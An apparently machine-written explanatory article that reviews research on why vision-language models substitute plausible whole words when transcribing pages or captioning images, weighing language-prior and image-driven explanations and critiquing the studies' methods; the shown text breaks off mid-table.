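# Whole-word substitutions in vision-language models: ignored images or errors driven by the image

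## How vision-language models read text and replace words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and writes text as output, one token at a time. A token is a short unit of text, often only a piece of a word. VLMs are now used to transcribe scanned pages, a task called optical character recognition (OCR) that older, more specialised software has performed for decades. The best VLMs make few mistakes on most pages. In one unusual kind of mistake, called a whole-word substitution, the model replaces a word on the page with a different word that is correctly spelled and fits the sentence. VLMs make a comparable error when they describe a photograph and name something typical of the scene but absent from it.

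Researchers disagree about why models substitute whole words. The wrong word may come mostly from the model's knowledge of language, the image itself may point to the wrong word, or weak evidence from the image may combine with a strong expectation from the text. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because making a model rely more on the image should help if the model made too little use of it, but could do harm if the image was the source of the error.

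### From page to text

A typical VLM consists of a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them (Lee, Ak and colleagues, *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, 2026). The encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and the connector converts these into vectors the language model can take as input.

In DeepSeek-OCR, a VLM for documents, the encoder cuts a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image of a page into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, and computes a vector for each. A compressor inside the encoder then reduces these vectors to 256 visual tokens (Wei, Sun and Li, *DeepSeek-OCR*, 2025). Other models compress less. Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose family, merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

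Each visual token starts from a region of the page that may hold several words or none. DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny mode represents a whole page with 64 visual tokens, while the text on the page may run to a thousand text tokens or more. The language model then has to recover many text tokens from each visual token. Wei and colleagues report that precision falls from 97% at fewer than ten text tokens per visual token to about 60% at twenty.

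The visual tokens next enter the language model's context, the sequence from which it computes what to write. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this step for the Qwen2.5-VL models: the patch vectors simply take their place in the context, like the vector of any other token. The context then holds the visual tokens, the user's instruction (the prompt) and whatever text the model has already written. From all of this the language model, in its role as decoder, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

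p(next token | image, prompt, earlier tokens)

Under greedy decoding, a common setting for transcription, the program adds the most probable token to the context and repeats the computation until the model produces an end token. The model computes each token's probability from both the image and the earlier text, and nothing in the design makes the image alone determine a word. After "has already been", the word "published" is likely based on the earlier text alone, and the visual tokens can only raise or lower that probability.

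Traditional recognisers such as Tesseract and Kraken, by contrast, first use a layout step to find the lines of text. A neural network then moves along each line, scoring the possible characters in each narrow strip. Many of these systems turn the scores into text with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which merges repeated characters and drops blanks. CTC treats its outputs as independent of one another. *A Benchmark of State-Space Models vs. Transformers and BiLSTM-based Models* (2026) points out that this rules out explicit language modelling.

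Traditional recognisers also have some expectations about spelling. In *Implicit Language Model in LSTM for OCR*, Sabir, Rawls and Natarajan (2018) tested recognisers built on LSTMs, networks that carry information along the line as they read, on natural text and on random strings of characters. The character error rate was 2.4% better on natural text, and the network had learned to use up to five characters of context. That is enough to favour a common letter sequence, but not to choose a word because it suits the sentence, so traditional recognisers differ from VLMs partly in degree. They also lack an open-ended text generator, so they cannot continue writing from a prompt as a VLM can.

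### Kinds of error

The table below shows four errors that VLMs can make when transcribing text. The Greek examples come from *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), which covers scholarly editions of Ancient Greek texts as well as Arabic. The English example comes from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind of error | On the page | In the transcription | What changed |
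|---|---|---|---|
| Diacritic slip | αὑτοῖς | αὐτοῖς | The breathing mark over the second letter |
| One-letter misreading | προσβολὴν | προσδολὴν | Beta became delta |
| Latin look-alikes | Παῦλος | ΠάULO | Latin letters replaced Greek ones |
| Whole-word substitution | Squeaker | Square | A different English word |

Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. No Greek dictionary contains προσδολὴν, and ΠάULO mixes Greek and Latin letters. The diacritic error is harder to see because αὑτοῖς ("to themselves") and αὐτοῖς ("to them") are both real words. "Square" is also hard to notice because it is an ordinary word.

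Liang and colleagues replaced some of the words in English documents with absurd ones ("Speaker" became "Squeaker"), rendered the altered text as a clean image and gave it to DeepSeek-OCR. They also scrambled letters within words. For "ayreadl", the model wrote the original word, "already". For "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", it wrote "expected", which was neither the printed string nor the original word. In a simpler case from Lee and colleagues, a VLM shown the typo "prbolem" returns "problem".

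Studies define whole-word substitution differently. Karamolegkou and colleagues require more than two single-letter edits between the word on the page and the word in the transcription. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" takes exactly two, so their rule would count it as a confusion of characters, although Lee and colleagues treat it as a prime example of rewriting. Frequencies from different studies are therefore hard to compare. On the Greek pages, at least, whole-word substitutions were not the main kind of error for any system. For Qwen3-VL-2B, for instance, 57% of errors were in accents and other surface marks. Whole-word substitutions are worth studying because they are hard to detect.

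### Why a wrong word barely moves the error rate

Two measures dominate the evaluation of OCR. The word error rate (WER) counts the edits that would turn the transcription into the correct text and divides by the length of the correct text:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of substituted words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words, and neither measure accounts for meaning.

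The English pages in Lee and colleagues' test set average 3,531 characters and 599 words. If a transcription of such a page had "Uruguay" where the original has "Paraguay", correcting it would take three character edits, adding 0.08 percentage points to the CER and 0.17 points to the WER. A CER of 1.72%, which is an excellent score on difficult historical material, amounts to about 61 character edits on a page of this length, enough for twenty such substitutions.

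*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) tested four traditional recognisers and 13 VLMs on 175 pages from an archive of microfilm produced mainly during Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Most of the archive consists of typewritten reports by government agencies. It is a source for human rights investigations, so a wrong name in a transcription can do real damage. Qwen 3.6, a general-purpose VLM, had the lowest median error rates when it ran in its reasoning mode, with a character error rate (CER) of 1.72% and a word error rate (WER) of 5.01%. DocTR, the traditional recogniser with the lowest median CER, had a CER of 5.74% and a WER of 25.15%.

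The VLMs' advantage is not uniform. DocTR had a slightly lower mean CER than Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode (10.23% against 11.17%), because the VLM's output was very bad on a small number of pages. Those failures show up in the averages, but Gardella and colleagues then compared transcriptions with the pages and found errors that barely affect them. Some VLMs silently corrected the original spelling, and did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. Some added names to lists of names, and some replaced the name of a person or country with a different one in sentences that still read naturally. The researchers had instructed the models that accept free-form prompts to preserve spelling and not to invent missing text.

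These substitutions are as hard to catch by proofreading as with the metrics. A proofreader who sees a garbled string will check the scan, but has no reason to check a plausible surname. A spelling checker also misses the substituted word because it is spelled correctly.

The cause of the substitutions is less clear. In most of the examples the relevant part of the image was clearly legible, so Gardella and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on learned expectations about names and places. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on selected examples. The researchers did not count how often the errors occurred or test the models with the image altered or removed. They also observe that the substituted words usually look similar to the correct ones, as one would expect if the image influenced the choice.

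Their definition of a hallucination has the same problem. It covers text that is linguistically plausible but lacks visual evidence or contradicts it, whereas mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a degraded page counts as an ordinary recognition error. If a smudged "a" turns the Spanish word "casa" (house) into "cosa" (thing), the error fits both descriptions, because it is a visual misreading that produces a plausible word contradicting the page. Deciding which description is right requires knowing how the model's output depended on the image, which the transcription alone doesn't show.

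### Language prior, dependence and grounding

The language prior is the probability that a model assigns to a word based on its training and the surrounding text, without the image. A strong prior is often useful, for example when a stain covers part of a word.

Image dependence is how much an output changes when someone removes or alters the image. An output is grounded when it is correct because of the part of the image it reports. Grounding therefore requires that the output depend on the image, that it depend on the right region, and that it be correct. An output can meet any one of these conditions and still fail another.

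If a stain completely hides the word "published" and the decoder supplies it from the context, the transcription is correct but not grounded in the image. The reverse happens when a model transcribes Παῦλος as ΠάULO. Latin letters are an improbable continuation of a Greek sentence, so the shapes on the page presumably led the model to produce them. The output is wrong even though it depends on the image, very likely on the right part of it.

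Altering only the relevant region of an image can test whether a model uses that region. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, did this with images that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They measured how strongly each of eleven models preferred the answer in the image ("eagle") to the expected one ("parrot"). For ten of the eleven, graying out the unexpected object reduced this preference more than graying out the rest of the image. Graying out an area of equal size elsewhere hardly changed the preference. Blurring or removing the entire image cannot show whether a model uses the relevant region, because it changes every region at once.

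A model can use the right region of an image and still produce the wrong word. Lee and colleagues highlighted a single word on a page, scrambled its letters and asked the model Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. They recorded attention, the weight the model places on each part of its input as it computes the next token. In some layers, the scrambled word received about twice as much attention as the same word unscrambled, but the model still restored the original spelling in 4.9% of cases. The attention figures are averages over all the scrambled words, most of which the model transcribed faithfully, and attention is only an indirect sign that the model used that part of the image.

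### Measuring dependence token by token

Removing the image and comparing whole transcriptions gives only a coarse measure of dependence. Image gain provides a finer one, with a value for each token t that the model wrote:

gain(t) = log p(t | image, prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(t | prompt, earlier tokens)

The left-hand term is the token's log-probability given the image, the prompt and the text so far. The right-hand term is its log-probability given only the prompt and the text so far, which is the language prior at that point. The difference between them is how much the image changed the token's log-probability.

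Both terms come from teacher forcing, which means feeding a model a fixed text and recording the probability it gives each token in turn. Karamolegkou and colleagues use the model's own transcription as the fixed text. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model transcribes the page in the ordinary way, and the researchers keep the result, errors included.
2. They feed this transcription back to the model together with the image and the prompt, and record the probability of each token given the tokens before it.
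3. They repeat the run with the same prompt and the same transcription but without the image.
4. They subtract the logarithms, token by token.

The comparison requires fixed text because a model writing freely without the image would soon produce a different text, and the two runs would have no matching tokens to compare. With teacher forcing, the model evaluates the same token after the same words in both runs, so only the image differs.

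A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so with natural logarithms, a gain of 0.17 means that the image made the token e^0.17 ≈ 1.2 times as likely, and a gain of 1.97 means e^1.97 ≈ 7 times as likely. These are the medians that Karamolegkou and colleagues found for whole-word errors in Greek in olmOCR-2-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, respectively. A gain of zero means that the image did not change the token's probability, and a negative gain means that it made the token less likely.

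The same ratio can come from very different probabilities. A sevenfold increase may take a token from 10% to 70%, or from 0.1% to 0.7%. A large gain also doesn't show that the token is correct, because the formula includes only the token that the model wrote. For a word of several tokens, the tokens' gains add up to the logarithm of the whole word's ratio, but the two medians above are for single tokens.

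### Three readings of a whole-word substitution

**The model ignores the image.** The visual tokens have little or no influence at the point of the error, and the decoder writes the word that the surrounding text and its training make likely. Liang and colleagues explain the substitution of "Square" for "Squeaker" this way, saying that linguistic probability took priority over visual evidence.

**The image causes the error.** The visual signal itself makes the wrong word more likely than the right one, so weakening the language prior would not correct the mistake. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) argue for this account in *When Visual Signals Mislead* to explain certain errors about materials, such as when a VLM recognises a denim jacket as a jacket but calls it leather.

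Both the image and the language prior contribute to every word the model chooses. A wrong word becomes more likely as the visual evidence weakens or the prior strengthens. Vankadaru and DuTell propose that the two contributions add on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other).

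## The case that the model ignores the image

On this view, a fluent wrong word comes from the model's language prior rather than the page. Liang and colleagues take a strong form of this view, attributing most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in its compressed modes to "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition".

Researchers can test whether the decoder guesses from language. If it does, it should make many more errors when the printed text doesn't make sense, and many of its errors should be words that a reader would have expected. It should also give a wrong word about the same probability with the image removed.

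Most of the evidence concerns the first prediction. Researchers usually alter a text and then render it as a clean image, so the altered text is the correct answer. A model that reads the page should copy the nonsense, while one that relies on its prior should "repair" it. Karamolegkou and colleagues give this reasoning for their own tests in Greek.

### Absurd sentences and scrambled letters

Liang and colleagues took 112 English pages of 600 to 2,500 text tokens from the Fox benchmark and replaced key nouns, verbs and phrases with absurd words that looked similar, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". DeepSeek-OCR transcribed the original and altered texts in three modes, which used 64 (Tiny), 100 (Small) and 256 (Base) visual tokens per page.

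The absurd words lowered average precision from 88.0% to 76.8% in Tiny mode, from 95.2% to 91.6% in Small mode and from 97.9% to 97.3% in Base mode. Precision fell most on crowded pages. In Tiny mode, it fell 2.4 points on pages of 600 to 700 text tokens and 23 points on pages of 1,100 to 1,200. In Base mode, it fell less than half a point on the same crowded pages. DeepSeek-OCR therefore relied heavily on the sense of the sentence when it had few visual tokens, and hardly at all when it had enough of them. It was not ignoring the image, because extra visual tokens would then not have helped.

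When Liang and colleagues shuffled the letters within 10% of the words, precision fell by 11.3 points in Tiny mode, 8.7 in Small and 3.9 in Base. Swapping just two letters in each of those words lowered it by 9.9, 7.2 and 4.2 points. If precision counts whole words, the altered words can account for a loss of at most ten points, so in Tiny mode the shuffling must also have caused errors in some unaltered words.

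The substitution of "Square" for "Squeaker" comes from the experiment with absurd words. In the same sentence, Liang and colleagues had changed "repeated" to "rebound", and DeepSeek-OCR wrote "rebroadcast". They take both errors as proof that the model's prior overrode what was in the image.

The two wrong words share many letters with the printed ones, though. "Square" begins with the same three letters as "Squeaker", and all of its letters appear in "Squeaker". "Rebroadcast" and "rebound" both start with "reb". A decoder guessing from the context alone would have had no particular reason to choose a word beginning with "squ". The prior may well explain why the output was an English word, but the image seems to have narrowed down which word.

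### Random text

In the harshest test, Liang and colleagues replaced all the words with strings of two to ten random letters in mixed case, keeping the pages at their original lengths. They ran DeepSeek-OCR and eleven other systems on these pages and on the ordinary text. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Precision on ordinary text | Precision on random text | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
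| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% | 36.2 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98.1% | 46.9% | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.7% | 56.8% | 41.9 |
| MonkeyOCR-3B | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 |

PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional recogniser, was worse than most of the VLMs on ordinary text but better than all of them on random text. Its score on random text shows that the letters were legible in the images, so bad rendering can't explain all of the VLMs' errors on these pages.

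Liang and colleagues go further and interpret the gap between roughly 90% and 20% as the share of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy that comes from guessing. That doesn't follow. A language model that received no image couldn't know which page to write, let alone get 88% of it right, so the clean-text score requires a great deal of information from the image. On their shortest pages, Liang and colleagues also reproduced the high precision that Wei and colleagues had reported, so the dispute is over where the accuracy comes from.

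Reading random text also requires more information from the image than reading English does. Each random letter is one of 52, counting capitals, so specifying it takes log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7 bits. A letter of running English takes around one bit on standard estimates, because the preceding text makes it largely predictable. A reader with limited visual information would therefore do much worse on random text, even if it used all of that information and used its prior only to fill in the rest.

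DeepSeek-OCR's Tiny mode uses 64 visual tokens, which at 16 patches per token correspond to an image of only 512 × 512 pixels. At that size, a page with 60 lines of text has about eight pixels of height per line, including the gap between lines. Tiny mode thus has a smaller image as well as fewer visual tokens, and Liang and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

These errors differ from the whole-word substitutions that the argument is meant to explain. DeepSeek-OCR read "qUtjpy" as "u'qtippy" and "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus". Neither output is a word in any language. Both look like poor attempts at reading, with letters added and capitals turned into lower case. In ordinary text, a word's position usually determines whether a letter is a capital. The experiment therefore provides little direct evidence about why the model sometimes writes fluent wrong words.

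Prior strength doesn't predict the losses very well. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a far larger language model than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but lost nine fewer points. MonkeyOCR-3B, which Liang and colleagues class with the other end-to-end models, kept 80% precision. They describe severe dependence on the prior as common to all end-to-end architectures, but the losses ranged from 17 to 68 points, which suggests that other features of the systems matter a lot.

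### Words restored to their original form

Lee and colleagues looked for errors that point more specifically to the prior. Their benchmark, FaithC4, consists of 1,455 single-page documents made from web text: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters of a word ("standard" becomes "sdanartd"), random substitution replaces every letter ("xkpmewqi"), and visual substitution replaces letters with similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). They didn't scramble the Chinese text because Chinese has no spaces between words. All the text was fully legible.

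The test covered eight general-purpose VLMs, five VLMs specialised in OCR and two traditional recognisers. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked only for the document's text and did not mention misspellings. On English pages, scrambling raised the WER by 0.12 points for docTR and 0.17 for Tesseract, the two traditional recognisers. It raised the WER by 3.42 points for olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised VLM, and by 6.90 for InternVL3.5-4B, a general-purpose one. The increase for Gemini-3-Flash, also a general-purpose VLM, was only 0.13 points.

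Lee and colleagues then sorted the errors on scrambled English words. They counted an error as a restoration if the model wrote the original word instead of the scrambled string printed on the page. The other categories were near misses within two edits of the printed string, looser resemblances and unrelated output. Restorations made up 58.6% of olmOCR's errors and none of the errors from Gemini-3-Flash, Tesseract or docTR.

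The paper describes these percentages as shares of the perturbed words, but they must be shares of the errors, because the four categories add up to 100% without including words that the model copied correctly. Scrambling affected 7.3% of the words. If LightOnOCR-2-1B had restored 53.7% of those, as the paper's description implies, the restorations alone would have raised its WER by 3.9 points, but its WER rose by only 1.40 points.

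Multiplying each share by the model's error rate on scrambled words gives an estimate of how often it really restored them:

| System | Type | Restorations as a share of errors | Error rate on scrambled words | Scrambled words restored (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised VLM | 58.6% | 4.81% | 2.8% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised VLM | 53.7% | 1.96% | 1.1% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General VLM | 46.4% | 10.40% | 4.8% |
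| Gemma4-E2B | General VLM | 35.5% | 5.54% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General VLM | 31.3% | 3.95% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General VLM | 24.0% | 3.37% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | General VLM | 0% | 0.60% | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0% | 0.69% | 0% |

An English page in FaithC4 has about 44 scrambled words, so olmOCR restored roughly one per page and copied nearly all the others letter for letter. Even one restored word per page is a serious problem for anyone who needs a literal transcription, but olmOCR is far from ignoring the image and writing the most likely words instead.

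The shares also fit badly with Lee and colleagues' explanation that general-purpose VLMs have the strongest language priors, specialised VLMs have weaker ones after training on documents, and traditional recognisers have essentially none. The two VLMs with the highest shares of restorations, olmOCR and LightOnOCR, are specialists. The general-purpose InternVL has the highest estimated rate, which supports the explanation somewhat, but olmOCR is second and Gemini-3-Flash, another general-purpose model, remains at zero. Lee and colleagues infer the strength of each model's prior from its type and never measure it. The specialists' results may be due to training pages that are nearly all correctly spelled, which would teach the models to expect real words in documents.

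The ordering of the three types is also less consistent outside English. On Chinese pages, random substitution reduced the CER of Qwen3-VL-4B by 0.22 points and raised Tesseract's by 0.70. On Korean pages, which Tesseract reads poorly even without substitutions, random substitution hurt Tesseract's accuracy more than any VLM's. The effect also did not steadily increase or decrease with model size. In a separate run on English pages, Qwen3-VL's WER rose by an average of 0.94 points at 2 billion parameters, 1.92 at 4 billion and 1.38 at 30 billion.

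Scrambling also raised olmOCR's error rate on the unaltered words, from 0.42% on the original pages to 3.76% on the scrambled ones. The language prior does not obviously explain this, since it should favour ordinary words in their ordinary places. Because the unaltered words make up 93% of the page, they account for about nine tenths of the extra errors, so a rise in WER on a perturbed page is a poor measure of how often a model restores words. Lee and colleagues suspect that the restorations and the errors on unaltered words share a mechanism, since Gemini-3-Flash neither restored words nor made many more errors on the unaltered text. However, they sorted only the errors on altered words, so the nature of the others is unknown.

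### Words in photographs

The same kind of error occurs with signs and labels. For *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), Shu, Lin and colleagues edited photographs so that "MOTEL" read "MMOTEL" and "PULL" read "PULLa". The VLMs still answered "MOTEL" and "PULL". Shu and colleagues call this semantic hallucination and attribute it to priors the language model acquired from coherent text.

They also built a benchmark, TextHalu-Bench, from 1,740 samples in public collections of street scenes, number plates, industrial labels and similar images. It concentrates on text with little meaning, such as isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 45.3, compared with 48.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.8 for humans.

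The human score shows that people can read nearly all of this text, but not that the models' failures come from the prior. Shu and colleagues also favoured text that was partly hidden, low in contrast or in unusual lettering, so a model could fail on this sample through weak vision alone. The edited signs are better evidence, but there are only a handful of them, and five of the six letters in "MMOTEL" spell "MOTEL". That image supports the wrong answer almost as well as the right one, so even a weak prior would be enough to produce the error.

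Shu and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the wrong and correct tokens at each layer of the language model. The correct token was relatively more probable in some middle layers than in others, and the wrong token tended to be relatively less probable in layers with more attention on the text in the image. When they mixed a small amount of output from the layer with the most attention on that text into the final layer, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score rose from 48.3 to 53.8. If the correct token is more probable than the wrong one in a middle layer, information from the image has reached at least that layer.

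### Changing the prior instead of the text

In all of these experiments, researchers altered the images and inferred the role of the prior from the model's errors. A more direct test would leave the images alone and strengthen the prior. Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *LinguDistill*, although their aim was to recover language ability that a VLM loses during training on images.

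They trained two versions of nanoVLM, a small VLM with 460 million parameters, on the same data for the same number of steps. One version was trained normally. The other also learned to imitate the output of the original text-only language model that nanoVLM's decoder came from. It did this only on tasks heavy in language and knowledge, and its training on documents and OCR was the same as the first version's.

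The second version was better at language tasks and worse at reading strings that are not words. It failed on 11 of 50 such strings, reading "PEAEC" as "peace", for example, while the version with ordinary training failed on 4. On 50 images of regular printed words, the two versions got 47 and 48 right. Stronger language expectations thus seem to have harmed reading mainly where the text was unpredictable, as the prior account predicts.

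The evidence is thin, though. The difference is only seven strings, and some of the failures did not produce real words. For example, "meltiid" became "meltid" and "eeorGg" became "gg". The second version also got worse at reading strings of digits, which contain no word to restore, dropping from 42 correct out of 50 to 38. It misread the handwritten word "beer" as "6er", which a language prior would not favor. Its largest losses came in finding the right field on receipts and forms. The training may have weakened its vision or its ability to locate text, as well as strengthening its prior.

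A smaller observation from the Uruguayan archive points the same way as "peace". Gardella and colleagues noticed that Surya-OCR, a specialised VLM, corrected spelling less often than the other VLMs did, but frequently chose English words where the Spanish text was visually ambiguous. Neither the shapes on the page nor the surrounding Spanish would favour English, so the preference presumably came from training.

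### Captions that mention absent objects

Testing the second prediction, that wrong words should depend little on the image, requires measuring that dependence. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured it for image captions in *Not All Tokens See Equally*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to describe 5,000 MSCOCO photographs in detail. A standard script then checked each object in the captions against human annotations of the photograph and marked it as truthful if present or hallucinated if absent.

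For each token, Ye and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the image. They removed the image by blocking the model's attention to the visual tokens, while leaving the text written so far in place. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

S = Σ p(x | image, text) · log [ p(x | image, text) / p(x | text) ]

The sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The logarithm is the image gain of x, so S is the average image gain, weighted by each token's probability with the image present. S is zero when the image doesn't change the token probabilities and positive otherwise.

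Hallucinated objects had a lower average S than truthful ones. Ye and colleagues conclude that the language prior drives hallucinations more than the visual input does. This is the most direct support for this form of the view, because it concerns the wrong words themselves and does not depend on unusual input.

The lower average S for hallucinated words is limited evidence that the model ignored the image. The average can be lower without being zero, and the image may still have contributed substantially to many of these words. S also shows that the image changed the probabilities but not in which direction, so a high value could come from the image pushing the model towards the wrong object or away from it.

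Earlier words in a caption are a further complication because they already carry information from the image. After "a plate with a knife and", the word "fork" is likely whether or not the model still has access to the image, even when a fork is really there. Hallucinated objects may therefore have low values because they tend to appear at predictable points in the caption. Ruling that out would require comparing them with truthful objects that were equally predictable from the text. Captions also differ from transcriptions, where the printed word determines the correct answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues' measurements on Greek and Arabic pages address transcription more directly.

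### Hard to see, ignored or outweighed

One objection to the prior account is that unfamiliar strings are harder for these models to encode. Their vision encoders and connectors learned from pages full of real words, and may represent "standard" more clearly than "sdanartd". Errors would then increase on strange text even if the decoder had no preference for real words. This objection is strong for Liang and colleagues' random pages, where the output was garbled.

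Poor vision is a much weaker explanation for FaithC4's restorations. A model that misperceives a few letters of "sdanartd" could produce any of a great many strings, and only one of them is "standard". By the rates that Lee and colleagues report, Tesseract and docTR together made about 300 errors on scrambled words, and none restored the original word. More than half of olmOCR's errors did. Poor vision may explain why a model could not identify the letters reliably, but explaining why so many of its errors restored the original word also requires a preference for real words.

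The random strings in FaithC4 are a second reason to doubt that VLMs misread scrambled words because unfamiliar strings are hard to see. "Xkpmewqi" is at least as unfamiliar as "sdanartd", yet all 13 VLMs made fewer errors on random strings than on scrambled words. The error rate for olmOCR was 1.41% on random strings and 4.81% on scrambled words, and for Qwen3-VL-4B it was 1.77% and 3.95%. The two traditional recognisers each had nearly equal error rates on both. Scrambled words were apparently difficult for the VLMs because they were close to real words.

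These low rates also show that current VLMs can read meaningless strings when the rest of the page is ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found the same with product codes in 150 real documents. They transcribed the pages with LightOnOCR or the specialised VLM MinerU2.5-Pro, then used a separate language model to pick out the codes, and got F1 scores of 98.4% and 99.1% respectively. The near-total collapse on Liang and colleagues' pages must be at least partly due to the mixed case, the absence of normal text or the particular models and modes they tested.

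So the language prior does contribute to these errors, but the model probably doesn't ignore the image. If the decoder disregarded the printed string and wrote what the context made likely, it should restore the original word about equally often, whatever replaced it. But Qwen3-VL-4B wrote "standard" only when the image showed something resembling it. In Lee and colleagues' test with single highlighted words, the model restored 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with look-alike letters, but never restored a word replaced by a random string.

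Many of these errors are better described as prior override, in which the image favours the right word but the language prior outweighs it. Lee and colleagues write of models "overriding evidence the model can see". When they warned Qwen3-VL-4B that the page might contain typos and told it to correct nothing, scrambling raised WER by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, although WER on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. The image was the same with or without the warning, so the model must already have had enough visual information to avoid some of its errors. WER doesn't show how many of these were restorations.

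The distinction matters for remedies such as contrastive decoding, which amplifies the image's influence on each token. This could recover a correct word that the prior had narrowly outweighed, but it would not help where the image had no influence.

In some cases the image seems to make almost no difference to the output. Liang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-OCR stories of increasing length, rendered as page images, until the text became too dense for the encoder. In Base mode, at 2,500 text tokens, the opening of the output was nearly correct, except that a bookstore on "Xingfu Road" was now on "Yingxiu Road". At 3,000 tokens the opening sentence was about the growth of the Internet, but the output still mentioned the bookstore, now on "Kingfisher Road", which shares four consecutive letters with "Xingfu". At 3,500 the model repeated "The first time in the past", and at 8,000 it wrote a fluent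 remark about a placeholder for an image.

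## The case that the image causes the error

Pages too dense for the encoder are an extreme case, but some researchers think poor vision also explains many errors on ordinary images. In their view, the model uses the image, but its visual signal is too weak to determine the answer or favours the wrong one. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such errors "visual-origin hallucination" in *Beyond Language Priors*. They offer the idea as a complement to the language-prior account, mainly for short answers.

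If they are right, removing the image should also remove the preference for the wrong answer, along with most of the model's right answers.

### Worse images and better encoders

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, a VLM from 2023, and POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object. Adding noise to the photographs, lowering their resolution or using a weaker vision encoder reduced the model's average accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%.

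The drop in accuracy is weak evidence, because any model that relies on the image will answer fewer questions correctly when it has less visual information, whatever caused its errors on clear photographs. The gain from the stronger encoder is better evidence, because better vision removed about a seventh of the original errors. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the choice of encoder has a significant effect on hallucination.

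In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusts an image's pixels step by step, within a small limit, to make the wrong answer more probable. Tiny changes were enough to flip the model's answer. The question stayed the same, so the change to the image must have caused the error. This shows that an image can drive a VLM to a wrong answer, but ordinary photographs have not been altered to cause errors. Image classifiers with no language model are vulnerable to the same attack.

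Other researchers found that the model's vision was adequate in many failures of this kind. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA's vision encoder on its own and found that it could detect whether an object was present in cases where the full model had answered wrongly, so those errors must have arisen after the encoder.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compared several kinds of question about the same photographs. Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly for 92.5% of objects that were present and 97.9% of absent objects unrelated to the scene, such as a statue at a baseball game. For absent objects that would suit the scene, such as a baseball cap, accuracy fell to 86.8%. When the question assumed the object was present ("What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"), the model rejected the false assumption in only 59.3% of cases.

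Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the models' visual recognition is good enough, because the models score highly on questions about present and unrelated objects. But a model could score well on both partly by guessing from the type of scene, since a bat is likely at a baseball game and a statue is not. The effect of the wording is stronger evidence against a purely visual explanation, because changing only the question, with the same photograph and missing object, led to many more errors.

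### Colours, materials and states

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing what happens without the image. They asked questions of the form "Is the [object] [attribute]? Answer yes or no" about photographs from VAW, a dataset that lists attributes each object has and attributes it lacks. They concentrated on questions whose correct answer is "no", so every "yes" is a false positive. There were 1,690 such questions about colour, 1,448 about material and 459 about state. Three models answered all 3,597 questions, giving 10,791 samples.

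Each model answered every question twice, once with the photograph and once with a plain grey image. Zhang and colleagues recorded two margins:

real-image margin = logit(yes | photograph, question) − logit(no | photograph, question)

blank-image margin = logit(yes | grey image, question) − logit(no | grey image, question)

A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability. The difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, called the margin, is the log-odds of "yes" against "no", so a positive margin means "yes". Zhang and colleagues treat the real-image margin as the visual signal and the blank-image margin as the language prior. Using Spearman's rank correlation, they found that false positives correlated strongly with the real-image margin and hardly at all with the blank-image margin, so they conclude that the language prior does not drive these errors.

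The strong correlation can't support that conclusion, because the real-image margin decides the answer. When the margin is above zero, the model answers "yes", and on these questions every "yes" is an error. So if a fraction p of the answers are errors, they are the fraction p with the highest margins. The rank correlation then depends only on p, and for a large sample it equals √(3p(1 − p)).

| Model | False positives on all "no" questions | √(3p(1 − p)) | Reported correlation, real-image margin | Reported correlation, blank-image margin |
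|---|---|---|---|---|
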